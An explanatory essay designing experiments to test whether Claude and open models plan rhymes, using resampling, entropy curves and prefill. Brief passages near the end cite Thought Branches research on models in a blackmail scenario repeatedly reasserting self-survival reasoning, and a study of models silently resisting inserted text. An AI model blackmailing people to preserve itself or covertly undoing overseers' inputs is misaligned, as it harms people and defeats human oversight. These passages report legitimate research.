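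The experiment needs a control for memorised couplets even when every line is new, because a new line can resemble an old one. One control is to change an early word that affects neither the rhyme nor the sense, such as turning "He saw a carrot" into "She saw a carrot". After the change, a model that is reciting will often write an incoherent or abruptly different second line, while one that is composing should write lines similar to those it wrote before. Including a few famous couplets would show what recitation looks like in that model. Discarding every poem for which the model keeps writing the same line would be a mistake, because a model that is firmly set on one ending might also repeat itself.

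The carrot couplet is still worth including, separately from the other poems, as a link to the original study. AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as February 2025, one month before Lindsey and colleagues published the poem. Memorisation is therefore less likely than in Opus 4.6, but still possible, because training data can include some later text.

The most useful control for topic is a pair of first lines that differ only in their last word. Ma and Rui made five such pairs for their experiments on open models: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" mean almost the same, but the first rhymes with words like "night" and the second with words like "appear". No pair of synonyms is perfect. "Fright" suggests something more sudden than "fear", and a second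 line might reflect that. Across dozens of pairs in many rhyme families, such differences in meaning should mostly affect the second lines in different ways, whereas a real effect of the rhyme should consistently make it easier for the model to end the line on the required sound.

Each rhyme family in a pair should include at least one common word that needs its own lead-in, so that the two endings don't require the same preparation. The experimenter can list the likely endings and their lead-ins before running the experiment.

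### Deciding what counts as a rhyme

Sorting thousands of lines by rhyme requires a program, and most researchers use the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. Carnegie Mellon University compiled this list of English words and their American pronunciations, written in codes for individual sounds. "Root" is R UW T and "fruit" is F R UW T. The two are a perfect rhyme because they match from the last stressed vowel to the end of the word. Under a looser rule, for vowel-only or assonant rhyme, only the vowels have to match.

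In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the choice of rule often changes whether a couplet counts as a rhyme. After a first line ending in "root", Qwen3-14B ended its second line with "fruit" and Qwen3-8B with "undo". "Fruit" passes both rules, but "undo" passes only the loose one. After "trees", Qwen3-32B ended with "leaves", which many readers would accept in a song but the strict rule rejects. Across all 985 first lines, Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of the time by the strict rule and 80% by the loose one, a difference of roughly 200 couplets.

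The loose rule also accepts more chance matches. The dictionary distinguishes 15 vowels, so if all were equally common, two unrelated words would match about 7% of the time. The real figure is higher because some vowels are much more common than others. The main result should therefore be based on the strict rule, with the result under the loose rule reported next to it.

Neither rule can handle the poem that led to these experiments. "Grab it" rhymes with "rabbit" across two words, but a program that compares only the last word of each line compares "it" with "rabbit" and records a failure. The same program would score "it" and "it" as a perfect rhyme, although the word is only repeated. New first lines should end in a single stressed syllable, and the scoring rule should count repeated words separately.

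Some words are missing from the dictionary. Ma and Rui point out that such gaps can lower the scores of some rhyme families more than others, which could produce a false difference between two conditions. Maar and colleagues made their own list of words for each family, but a list can have gaps too. The safest course is to have someone score every unlisted word by ear, without knowing which first line it followed. The same person can score words with two pronunciations, such as "wind" and "tear", and words ending in "-ow", which is pronounced differently in "snow" and "now".

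The program also needs an estimate of how often each rhyme family turns up by chance. "Light", "night" and "bright" are common in English verse even when the previous line doesn't rhyme with them. Maar and colleagues use the average frequency of the families that do not rhyme with the first line. A separate baseline for each family would be better. For "-ight", it would be how often the model ends the second line with an "-ight" word when the first line ends in another sound.

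### How many samples, and from how many poems

If a share p of n samples for a single poem has some property, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 samples, the margin is widest at a rate of 50%, where it is 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or 4.4 percentage points either way. At 22%, the rate of "rabbit" endings in Anthropic's free condition, it is 3.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The margin is wider when comparing two first lines, because both rates are uncertain. With 500 samples for each and rates near 50%, the margin on the difference is 6.2 points.

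All of this concerns one poem. Having the model write the carrot couplet many times gives a precise rate for that couplet, but not for couplets in general. Poems differ, and measuring how much they differ requires testing more of them.

Ma and Rui's work on the open model Gemma-3-27B shows the effect on real data. They replaced activity at the newline with activity from the other line of a synonym pair, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme. With five pairs and 20 samples for each, the average was 63%, but individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Treating the 100 samples as independent would give a margin of about 9 points. Ma and Rui instead resampled whole pairs, repeatedly drawing five at random from their five with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varied. This gave an interval of 48% to 78%, a margin of 15 points, and even that may be too narrow with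 only five pairs.

An invented example shows how best to use a fixed number of samples. Suppose the true rate averages 50% across all poems of a certain kind, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between poems, and the experimenter wants to estimate that average from 500 samples.

| Poems | Samples per poem | Margin on the average for all such poems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 39 points |
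| 5 | 100 | 18 points |
| 50 | 10 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4.4 points |

One sample from each of 500 poems would give the best estimate of the average. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of their poems, so a test should also be able to show whether some poems respond to the rhyme and others do not, which requires a fair number of samples from each poem.

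A reasonable compromise would be 60 synonym pairs with 50 samples for each of the two first lines, which makes 6,000 short replies, or fewer than 100,000 tokens of output. If the effect of changing the rhyme varied between pairs by 20 points, again an invented figure, the margin of error on the average effect would be just under 6 points. An experiment of this size would easily detect a shift like the one from 66% to 26% in the earlier invented example, but would probably miss one of 3 or 4 points. A handful of poems could have 500 samples each, for comparison with the original study.

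### What to fix before the first run

An experimenter can measure many properties of a line of verse, such as its length, its first word, whether it contains "like" and whether it mentions an animal. If 20 such properties are tested at the usual 5% threshold and none of them depends on the rhyme, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to, assuming the tests are independent. An experimenter who chooses what to measure after looking at the lines will nearly always find a property that appears to depend on the rhyme.

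Registering the plan publicly before collecting data prevents this. The plan should fix these points:

- the exact model version, the API version, the prompt and the settings
- the list of poems, and the grounds for excluding one
- the rhyme rule, including the treatment of repeated and unlisted words
- the one property of the early words that decides the main result
- the number of samples, and the smallest effect that would count as planning

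Stating the predicted effect size in advance matters most for a negative result, because an experimenter who finds no difference could otherwise choose that size afterwards.

The experimenter has to look at some of the data to choose which property to count, so a third of the pairs can be used for exploration and the rest for the registered test. The experimenter should also publish every reply in full, because once Haiku 4.5 is retired, as its predecessor was, the saved lines will be the only way to check the scoring or try a different rule.

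## Finding the point at which the last word is settled

The last word of a line can be easy to guess after three or four words or hard to guess until just before the end. An experimenter can measure this on a Claude model that accepts prefill by cutting a line short and having the model finish it many times. Repeating this at every word gives a curve showing how the possible endings narrow as the line grows.

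The curve can show whether a line's early words help predict its ending, though like any set of sampled lines, it can't show whether the model is planning or improvising. If several endings are likely and the early words don't help predict which one will appear, the model is not preparing for one word over another.

### Cutting the line and finishing it again

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a first line, sample 50 second lines and record the last word of each.
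2. Pick one of these lines at random as the base line, such as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".
3. Prefill its first word, "His", and have the model finish the line 50 times. Do the same with "His hunger", then "His hunger was", until only the last word is missing.
4. At each cut, calculate how concentrated the endings are, and plot the results against the number of words already written.
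5. Repeat with other base lines and other poems.

A prefilled opening leaves the model in the same state as if it had written the opening itself, so the new endings are fair samples of how the base line could have continued.

A reasonable rule is to count the last word as settled at the first cut where it makes up at least 90% of the endings, provided it also does so at every later cut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model partway through its reasoning would give the correct answer if asked now from whether it would still do so at every later point. The stricter standard suits rhyme because "rabbit" could reach 90% after one word and lose its lead after the next. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, so the experimenter should register it in advance.

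### Measuring the spread of the endings

Entropy measures how spread out the endings are. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible ending. It is zero when the line always ends in the same word, one bit when two words are equally likely, and two bits when four are. 2^H is the effective number of equally likely endings.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the line begins, 60% of endings are "rabbit", 25% are "habit" and 15% are something else. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74 = 1.35 bits, equivalent to about 2.6 equally likely words. Suppose also that adding "His hunger was" leaves these shares unchanged, and that the model then writes "like" half the time and "a" the other half.

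| Line so far | "rabbit" | "habit" | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or "His hunger was" | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.35 bits |
| "His hunger was like" | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.54 bits |
| "His hunger was a" | 30% | 48% | 22% | 1.51 bits |

After "like", the entropy falls to the equivalent of about 1.5 words. After "a", it rises because "habit" and "rabbit" are now closer to equally likely. An experimenter with only one base line could conclude either that the fourth word nearly settles the ending or that it makes the ending less certain. The entropy averages 1.03 bits over the two branches, so the fourth word removes about a third of a bit of uncertainty on average. This average reduction should be above zero if the model prepares for particular endings.

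Grouping rare words as "other" lowers the measured entropy. If the 15% in the first row were fifteen different words at 1% each, counting them separately would raise the entropy from 1.35 to 1.94 bits. The same grouping rule should apply at every cut.

The unsteered results from Lindsey and colleagues give the entropy of the last word at two points in the line. It was 1.87 bits when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the whole line, counting its rarer endings as one group, and 0.70 bits when the model continued from "starving". The published figures don't show which of the six words in between lowered the entropy.

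### Why the experiment needs unrhymed lines

The ending of a line becomes easier to predict as the line grows, even when nothing has to rhyme. Averaged over many lines, another word of context never increases the entropy of the ending, and the entropy is zero once the last word is written. The average entropy therefore falls to zero for any writer, and only the timing of the fall is informative.

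Language models also tend to have fewer plausible next tokens as a text goes on. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found this in open models even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then shrank again as the model continued. They suggest at one point that the narrowing may reflect a plan for the rest of the text, but it is poor evidence of one because it also occurs after random strings.

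As a control, the experimenter gives the model the same first lines but asks for a second line that does not rhyme. The experimenter picks base lines of the same length and topic as the rhymed ones, then cuts them at the same points. The averages below are invented.

| Words written | Rhymed lines | Share of starting entropy left | Unrhymed lines | Share of starting entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
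| 0 | 1.35 bits | 100% | 4.50 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 1.28 bits | 95% | 4.10 bits | 91% |
| 4 | 0.68 bits | 50% | 3.38 bits | 75% |
| 6 | 0.41 bits | 30% | 1.80 bits | 40% |

The large gap in the first row shows only that far fewer words rhyme with "grab it" than could end an ordinary line. Because the starting points differ so much, the share of uncertainty lost is easier to compare than the number of bits. After four words, the rhymed lines have lost half their uncertainty and the unrhymed lines a quarter. The narrowing of options that occurs in lines generally accounts for a quarter, so only the other 25 percentage points could be due to rhyme. Even those could come from stock phrases that lead to common rhymes.

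Small samples distort this comparison because they miss rare endings and so underestimate the entropy. For K possible endings and N samples, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 50 samples, the shortfall is about 0.03 bits for three endings but 0.27 bits for twenty, so it affects the unrhymed lines more.

*PoeLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar subtraction. It compares the predictions of two Spanish language models on the same text, an ordinary one and one trained to receive the length and rhyme sound of each phrase in advance. Knowing the rhyme and length helped most near the rhyme word. That suggests most of an ordinary line doesn't depend much on its final sound, but the test text was mainly prose, whose writers had no rhyme to prepare for.

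The control lines should be verse, because verse differs from prose in more than rhyme. In Manin's *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate in natural language* (2006), more than 8,000 players of an online game guessed words missing from Russian texts. Words in poetry and prose were about equally hard to guess. Manin argues that rhyme and metre make a word easier to guess, while the less predictable meaning of poetry makes it harder. Comparing rhymed couplets with prose could therefore hide an effect of rhyme.

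### What resampling has shown in other kinds of text

Nobody appears to have published such a curve for couplets, but researchers have used the method on other text for several years. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) sampled completions of sentence openings that could be parsed in two ways, and used the share of completions that fit each reading to measure the model's uncertainty.

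*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study. They started with GPT-3.5's most likely answer to a question. At every token of that answer, they tried up to ten alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to detect abrupt changes in the distribution of those answers.

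The results varied widely among the seven tasks, with 30 examples of each. In simple puzzles about flipping a coin, the answer was usually predictable from the start, and the test found no abrupt changes. In puzzles that required joining the last letters of four names, 63% of the answers had at least one abrupt change, and many stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the result. In one film question, the correct actress remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote the wrong name. Nearly every continuation after that gave the wrong answer.

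The task most like a couplet was a five-sentence story that had to end with one of two given sentences. The likely ending changed abruptly in only 7% of the stories, and in many others it drifted from one sentence to the other. The rhyme in a couplet may well drift the same way, in which case no single word would settle it.

Bigelow and colleagues also found abrupt changes at seemingly trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket. They suggest that models may decide what to say as they go, whereas people usually have some intention before they speak. But such changes don't show that a model chooses its rhymes as it goes, because a trivial word can also change which ending a planning model chooses from the candidates it already has.

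Their method used about a million tokens per answer, although 10 to 20 samples gave nearly the same number of changes as 30. It also used token probabilities, which aren't needed when sampling directly from each cut, because the alternative next words then appear in proportion to their probabilities.

Among later studies, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples 16 continuations at each cut and *Thought Anchors* (2025) samples 100. Very small samples are risky. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used ten, and reports that a model was 70% likely to comply with a request after beginning its reasoning "Okay, so I need to", but 40% likely after "Alright, so I need to". With ten samples each, that is seven compliant continuations against four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

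Making only one cut per text takes less compute. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each piece of reasoning at a fixed fraction of its length, regenerates the rest and checks whether the original answer returns. An experimenter could do this with hundreds of couplets, cutting each second line halfway. The baseline would be how often two versions of the second line, both sampled from its beginning, end in the same word.

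### Reading the curves

A curve that starts low may mean that the model commits to an ending early, but a small rhyme family would have the same effect. Maar and colleagues print four continuations of "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" that the open model Gemma 2 9B wrote without steering. Three end in "trick" and one in "stick". The endings vary little, but the lines hardly prepare for them. One reads "And stood for ages, strong against the trick". If the model had planned that line around "trick", the word should have fit better.

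Training a model to hold conversations narrows its output further. Yang and colleagues found that such training could cut the effective number of options at the start of a text from about 12 to 1.2. A Claude model may therefore repeat the same rhyme only because its output is repetitive in general. The unrhymed lines also help here, since they show how repetitive the model is when it doesn't have to rhyme.

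A sharp drop at one word shows where the text fixes the ending, but the model may first represent that ending at a different point. Kortukov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's eventual behaviour from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. The classifiers identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, on test cases that included many where the text so far could still lead either way. In couplets by open models, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme much better from activity at the end of the first line than from activity at the words of the second. So a big drop caused by "like" in the carrot couplet would not show that the model first thought of a rabbit there.

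The most informative result would be a curve that starts high and stays flat until the last word. This would mean the early words fit every likely ending equally well, which would count against the claim that the model writes the line towards one of them. The model could still be preparing for the sound the endings share, or the endings might all suit the same lead-in. A curve that starts near zero can't provide this evidence because it can't fall much further.

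### Faults that distort the curve

**Temperature.** If the model writes both the base line and the continuations at temperature 0, every cut reproduces the base line exactly, and the entropy is zero throughout. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result follows from the settings alone, so it isn't evidence that the model was committed to the ending from the first word. Temperatures between 0 and 1 also make the endings look more settled than they are. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) corrects for this by recalculating each continuation's probability at temperature 1, which requires token probabilities. With Claude, keeping the default temperature of 1 avoids the problem.

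A prefill that stops partway through a word may split a token and force the model to continue from tokens it would never have written. It is safest to end the prefill after a whole word and leave any punctuation for the model to add.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* warns that a prefill ending in a space causes an error. The line must therefore be cut before the space, as in "His hunger was like", so that the model supplies the space along with the next word.

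Lines differ in length, so the sixth word may end one line and fall in the middle of another. Averaging by word number would mix the two and blur any sharp drop. Bigelow and colleagues put positions in every text on a scale from 0 to 1. For lines of about seven words, it is simpler to average only base lines of equal length, or to count backwards from the rhyme.

The model may add a comment, start a new poem or never finish the line. The experimenter should take the last word before the first line break and put unusable replies in a separate category, as *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* does. Dropping them would change the curve if the model fails more often after some cuts than others.

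One check can catch several of these faults. If the experimenter draws the base lines at random and changes no settings, the endings at every cut, averaged over all base lines, should match those of the original lines. If 60% of the original lines end in "rabbit", about 60% of the lines finished from the second word should too, and so should about 60% of those finished from the fifth. Similarly, resampling random answers to exam questions under unchanged settings can't lower their average accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply when they resampled a model's answers from the 25th or 200th token, and they take this as a sign that the model was committed to its original path, but the settings or the selection of answers probably differed. If the couplets show a similar mismatch, the experimenter has to find the fault before interpreting the curve.

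## Forcing the line towards other endings

Cutting a line short and resampling it uses only words the model wrote itself. An experimenter can go further and prefill words that lead away from the model's usual ending. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefilled reply stops after "it would be green because". Claude then has to give a reason for green, even if it would have named another colour. A model finishing a line of poetry has more choice, because it can find a different rhyme that suits the new words, return to its usual rhyme, or stop rhyming.

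Forcing a word can't expose a hidden choice of ending, because a transformer doesn't make one. The useful evidence is in the words the model adds between the forced opening and the end of the line. The required rhyme influences those words if the model plans, but only the last word if it improvises.

### The prompt and its control

In every test, the user's message is "Write some lines of verse. Reply with the verse only." The prefill supplies a heading, the first line and the forced opening of the second. For the carrot couplet it could read:

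> Two lines of rhymed verse:
> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,
> His hunger was a powerful

If the model adds "habit", the reason could be the rhyme, or it could be that "powerful habit" is a familiar phrase. To find out, the experimenter forces the same words after a first line that means the same but requires no rhyme:

> Two lines of unrhymed verse:
> He saw a carrot and had to have one,
> His hunger was a powerful

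The first line has to change along with the heading. If it still ended in "grab it", the instruction not to rhyme might make the model avoid "rabbit" and "habit", which would exaggerate the difference between the two conditions. Ending the line in "have one" prevents this because neither word rhymes with it.

Suppose that "rabbit" is the model's most common ending when nobody forces the line. A forced line can then have four outcomes:

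- a return to the original word, "rabbit"
- a switch to another word that rhymes with the first line, such as "habit"
- loss of rhyme, where the line makes sense but ends on an unrelated sound
- loss of sense, which includes broken grammar, added comments and lines that never finish

A line that rhymes but makes no sense belongs in the last group, because a model can always rhyme if it ignores the meaning. Some cases will be borderline. The open model Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and readers could disagree about whether that makes sense. Nainani and colleagues attribute the line to improvisation. Whoever scores the lines should not know which first line each one followed.

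### Words that suit another rhyme

In Anthropic's steering experiment, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" after the team suppressed "rabbit". Using "His hunger was a powerful" as a prefill reveals little about planning, because the next word will usually be the last, and a planning model and an improvising one should both choose a rhyme that fits there. Both should switch to "habit", while in the control both should prefer something like "force". If the model still wrote "a powerful rabbit", that would show how heavily it favours the word, but either kind of model could do so.

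Stopping one word earlier makes the test more useful. After "His hunger was a", the model will usually write at least one more word before the ending. If the model plans its rhymes, this word should suit a rhyming ending better than the word it writes in the control. For example, it might choose "nasty" or "lifelong" because they go well with "habit". If it improvises, the mixture of words should be the same in both conditions.

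The regeneration test that Maar and colleagues use on open models can measure how well the added words suit the ending. If the model sees "His hunger was a nasty" without the first line and continues with "habit" more often than it does after the control openings, the added word makes that ending more likely even without the first line.

### An article that rules out the expected word

English requires "a" before "rabbit" and "an" before "otter", so a writer has to know the next word to choose the right article. A researcher on Anthropic's 2025 work gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The model has to anticipate "astronomer" to write "An".

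*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen3-14B, an open model, usually wrote "an" where the next word called for it, as in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the coming word made the models worse at writing "an" but had little effect on "a". That makes sense if models write "a" by default and have to anticipate the next word only to write "an". So a model that writes "a" before "rabbit" gives almost no evidence of planning, and forcing "an" is a more useful test.

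The prefilled line is "His hunger was like an". Neither "rabbit" nor "habit" can directly follow "an", but the model can add a word first, as in "an angry rabbit" or "an old habit". A planning model should add such a word more often when the line has to rhyme than in the control, while an improvising model should add one equally often in both. Either model could end the line in "rabbit" more often when rhyme is required, because even an improvising model tries to rhyme when it reaches the last word. If the model writes "an rabbit", the experimenter should count it as loss of sense.

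In this test, a model could add a word merely to avoid ending the line on something that doesn't rhyme, without planning any particular ending. Adding "angry", which prepares for an animal, is therefore better evidence of planning than adding "endless", which doesn't prepare for anything in particular.

Another check is to use a first line that rhymes with a noun starting with a vowel. After "He saw a carrot he longed to take", the model can follow "an" directly with "ache". If it plans its rhymes, it should insert a word between "an" and the rhyme less often than it does after "grab it".

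### A diverting word at each position

The third design starts from a line the model wrote, such as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experimenter keeps the opening words, replaces the next word with an unexpected one, and has the model finish the line.

| Position of the diverting word | Prefilled second line |
|---|---|
| First | Thunder |
| Second | His umbrella |
| Third | His hunger whistled |
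| Fourth | His hunger was seven |
| Fifth | His hunger was like wet |
| Sixth | His hunger was like a wooden |

Some of these words are stranger than others, so each position needs several. Otherwise, a low rate of return at the fourth position might be due to the word "seven" and not to the position.

After "Thunder", a planning model has the rest of the line to get back to "rabbit", and might write "Thunder startled the greedy rabbit". An improvising model would continue as it does in the control, perhaps with thunder rolling over the hills, and would choose a rhyme only at the end, so its lines should more often fail to rhyme or to make sense. After "a wooden", the model has little room to prepare, so the endings should be nearly the same whether it plans or improvises. Planning would show up as a difference between the rhymed lines and the control in the words that follow the diversion,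 especially when the diversion comes early.

One diversion may not keep the model away from "rabbit". Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Thought Branches*. When they removed sentences from language models' written reasoning, the models often expressed the same idea again later. They defined an idea's resilience as the number of times they had to intervene before it stopped coming back. In a scenario where a model could blackmail someone, statements about the model's own survival stopped coming back after about one to four interventions.

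If a couplet still often ends in "rabbit" after one diverting word, the experimenter could add a second, then a third, and count how many it takes before fewer than 10% of completions end that way. A high count would mean that the model strongly favours "rabbit", but it would be evidence of planning only if the words in between also differed from the control.

### A finished line that does not rhyme

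In the last design, the experimenter prefills the whole second line with an ending that doesn't rhyme, then observes the next line. Under the heading "Two lines of rhymed verse:", the poem would be over and the model might stop or comment. The prompt therefore asks for a third line that has to rhyme:

> Three lines that all rhyme:
> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,
> His hunger was that of a starving horse,

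The prefill stops at the comma, and the model writes the line break itself. A third line ending in "rabbit" returns to the original word, and one ending in "habit" keeps the original rhyme. If the line ends in "course" or "force", the model has switched to the rhyme of the forced line. The model may also rhyme with neither line, or stop to correct the horse, which counts as loss of sense.

The model can still read the first line when it writes the third, and "grab it" could suggest "rabbit" again. So "rabbit" in the third line need not be a plan left over from the end of the first. A model that plans and one that improvises could both end the line with "rabbit", or both follow "horse".

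The control has the heading "Three lines of unrhymed verse:", the first line ending in "have one", and the same line about the horse. If the model plans, the third line should open differently from the control, in ways that prepare for a rhyme; if it improvises, the openings should be the same. This design gives the model more room to prepare than the others do, because the model writes a complete line of its own. A line break also follows the forced words, so any plan the model forms there can take them into account.

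### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter forces "His hunger was like an" and collects 200 continuations in each condition. All the numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Rhyme required ("grab it") | Control ("have one") |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "rabbit" | 84 | 16 |
| Ends in another word that rhymes with "grab it" | 26 | 4 |
| Makes sense, other ending | 74 | 172 |
| Loss of sense | 16 | 8 |
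| **Total** | **200** | **200** |
| Lines with at least one word between "an" and the last word | 156 | 104 |
| Of those, lines where the added words suit an animal | 109 | 42 |

The model returned to "rabbit" in 42% of the rhymed lines and 8% of the controls. The difference is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. So the rhyme requirement brings the model back to "rabbit", and the subject of hunger and carrots alone would seldom have done so. A model that improvises could also produce this result, by adding an adjective for other reasons and then choosing "rabbit" at the end because it rhymes.

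The added words are harder to explain by improvisation. The model put at least one word between "an" and the last word in 78% of the rhymed lines and 52% of the controls, a difference of 26 points, give or take about 9. If it had done so equally often in both conditions, the returns to "rabbit" would not have been evidence of planning.

A model that only avoids ending on the wrong sound would also add more words, but it would not be expected to favour words that suit an animal. In the rhymed lines with added words, those words suited an animal 70% of the time, compared with 40% in the control. The margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 12 points. Most plausibly, for this poem, the model used the required rhyme before the last word and was already preparing for an animal. "Grab" may also suggest an animal slightly more than "have" does, so the experimenter would need to find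 the same pattern across many poems.

### Why prefill is weaker than steering

In a transformer, the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so words after the newline can't change the activity at the newline. Any "rabbit" and "habit" features active there stay the same whether the experimenter forces "His hunger was a powerful" or "Thunder".

Anthropic's team changed the model's internal activity at the newline, left every visible word alone and let the model write the rest. When they suppressed "rabbit" and the model wrote "a powerful habit", the change in activity had caused the change in the text. In a prefill experiment, the experimenter supplies "a powerful" and the model adds "habit". The line is the same, but the experimenter has written the part that would have been evidence of planning, and most readers could have guessed the word the model added.

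Ma and Rui call a position in the text, at a particular layer of the model, a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activity there with activity from a run with a different target rhyme makes the model produce that rhyme. Prefill experiments can't show that a position meets this stricter requirement, because they don't replace the activity there while keeping the words the same.

A prefill test can show how the ending depends on the words before it, and how the words after the forced opening depend on the rhyme requirement, but not that something stored at the newline is responsible for either. If the model returns to "rabbit" after a diversion, it may be using candidates from the newline or working out the rhyme again from "grab it". Hanna and Ameisen could separate such effects in open models by combining steering with swapping the words before the rhyme.

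Prefill has one advantage over strong steering, in that the model still computes its activations normally from the text. But the prefilled text may be abnormal, and the model may react to that.

### Whether Claude notices the inserted words

In a study published in June 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how Claude and other models react to inserted text. They generated 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and put each to a model in seven wordings. They kept only the questions for which the model gave the same answer all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in favour of the option the model normally rejected.

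Wang and colleagues inserted either a passage of reasoning inside visible tags, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply. They then asked the model whether it had written all of its text, and allowed only "me" or "not me" as an answer. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 34% of cases with inserted reasoning, 35% with an inserted opening and 9% with an inserted earlier reply. It never gave that answer when all the text was its own.

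Wang and colleagues separately recorded resistance, meaning that the model's final answer went against the inserted text. Often a model noticed the insertion or resisted it, but did not do both. With an inserted opening, the closest case to a forced line of verse, Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without recognising it in 12%.

In a poem, resistance without comment is the greater problem. Of the 596 replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted, 63% contained a word such as "actually" or "honestly" as the model changed direction, but 40% showed no sign of a change (some replies fell into more than one category). A line of verse has little room for "actually", so a model undoing the experimenter's words would probably do it silently, and the result would look just like a return to "rabbit". The control helps because it contains the same foreign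 words, so a general tendency to undo them should affect both conditions.

These results concern stated preferences and may not carry over to poems. A half-written line about hunger states no position for the model to defend, though the model might treat its favourite rhyme much like a favourite drink. Nobody appears to have measured this for verse.

An experimenter could measure whether the model notices a forced line by asking after every line, forced or not, whether it wrote all of it. The question has to come afterwards because a warning in advance could easily change the poem. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 about inserted text in advance, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. In their detection tests on the open model Llama 3.1 70B, G. and Lindsey used an even stronger cue, telling the model there was a 50% probability that researchers had written the start of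 its reply.

Detection also depends on how models are asked. Opus 4.5 detected more insertions when Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering, so 35% is not an upper limit on what it can notice. When they only asked models to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

### Taking the forced words from the model's own samples

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a forced opening is less conspicuous when it imitates the model's normal style. When the inserted text was modelled on five of Opus 4.5's ordinary replies, detection fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of insertion. When another Claude model or another company's model rewrote the text in its own style, the odds of detection were about five times higher for Opus 4.5 and 23 times higher for Haiku 4.5, which is the natural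 choice for the prefill tests.

The forced words should come from what the model writes in response to the same prompt. Text the same model wrote in a different situation is not enough. In those tests, Opus 4.5 had written the original insertions itself, but under an instruction to argue for a given option, and it still disowned about a third of the reasoning and openings.

*Thought Branches* supports this with a direct comparison. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into models' reasoning to see whether they would deter blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, had little effect, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated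 the blackmail. If an experimenter forces a handwritten phrase into a couplet and the ending doesn't change, they could likewise mistake a poor insertion for a firm plan.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) raises a related concern that prompts written by people may differ from the text a model generates, with unknown effects on how it plans. In a couplet, this applies to both the first line and the forced words. The experimenter has to supply a first line, but can at least keep the second line close to the model's own writing.

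The experimenter samples 500 unforced second lines in each condition and looks for less common openings that lead away from the usual ending. An opening with a probability of 2% should appear about ten times. One with a probability of 0.5% has an 8% chance of not appearing, so finding very rare openings takes more samples.

The opening should also occur at similar rates in both conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that "His hunger was a powerful" begins 6% of the rhymed lines but only 0.2% of the controls. That difference would itself suggest planning, since the model seems to prepare for "habit" only when the line has to rhyme. But the phrase would be a poor choice for forcing, because it would be ordinary output for the model in one condition and unusual in the other. If "His hunger was a" begins 12% of the rhymed lines and 9% of the controls, it is a much safer choice.

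This remedy suits some of the designs better than others. The model should produce openings that contain "an" on its own, along with some finished lines that fail to rhyme. But it may never write "His umbrella" after a line about a carrot, so the diverting words have to be the least common ones it actually produces at each position. These will divert the line less than the words in the table, and any test with stronger words belongs in a separate analysis.

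### When the model refuses prefill

Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefill, so the experimenter must put the unfinished line in the user's message. The request could read: "Below is an unfinished rhyming couplet. Continue from exactly where it stops and write only the missing words." The first line and the forced opening follow. In the control, "two unfinished lines of unrhymed verse" replaces "an unfinished rhyming couplet."

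The model must not reason in writing before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the old setting for switching reasoning off, and Anthropic's migration guide gives "between_tools" as the replacement. With that setting and no tools in the request, the model returns only text.

This request differs from prefill in two ways. The model reads the opening as the user's words rather than its own, and it begins a new reply instead of continuing in the middle of a line. It may correct the user's phrase, write a different line or repeat the whole couplet. Repetition is a particular problem because the model writes its own line break after reading the forced words, so it can choose an ending to suit them before it begins the line. The experimenter should put such replies in a separate category.

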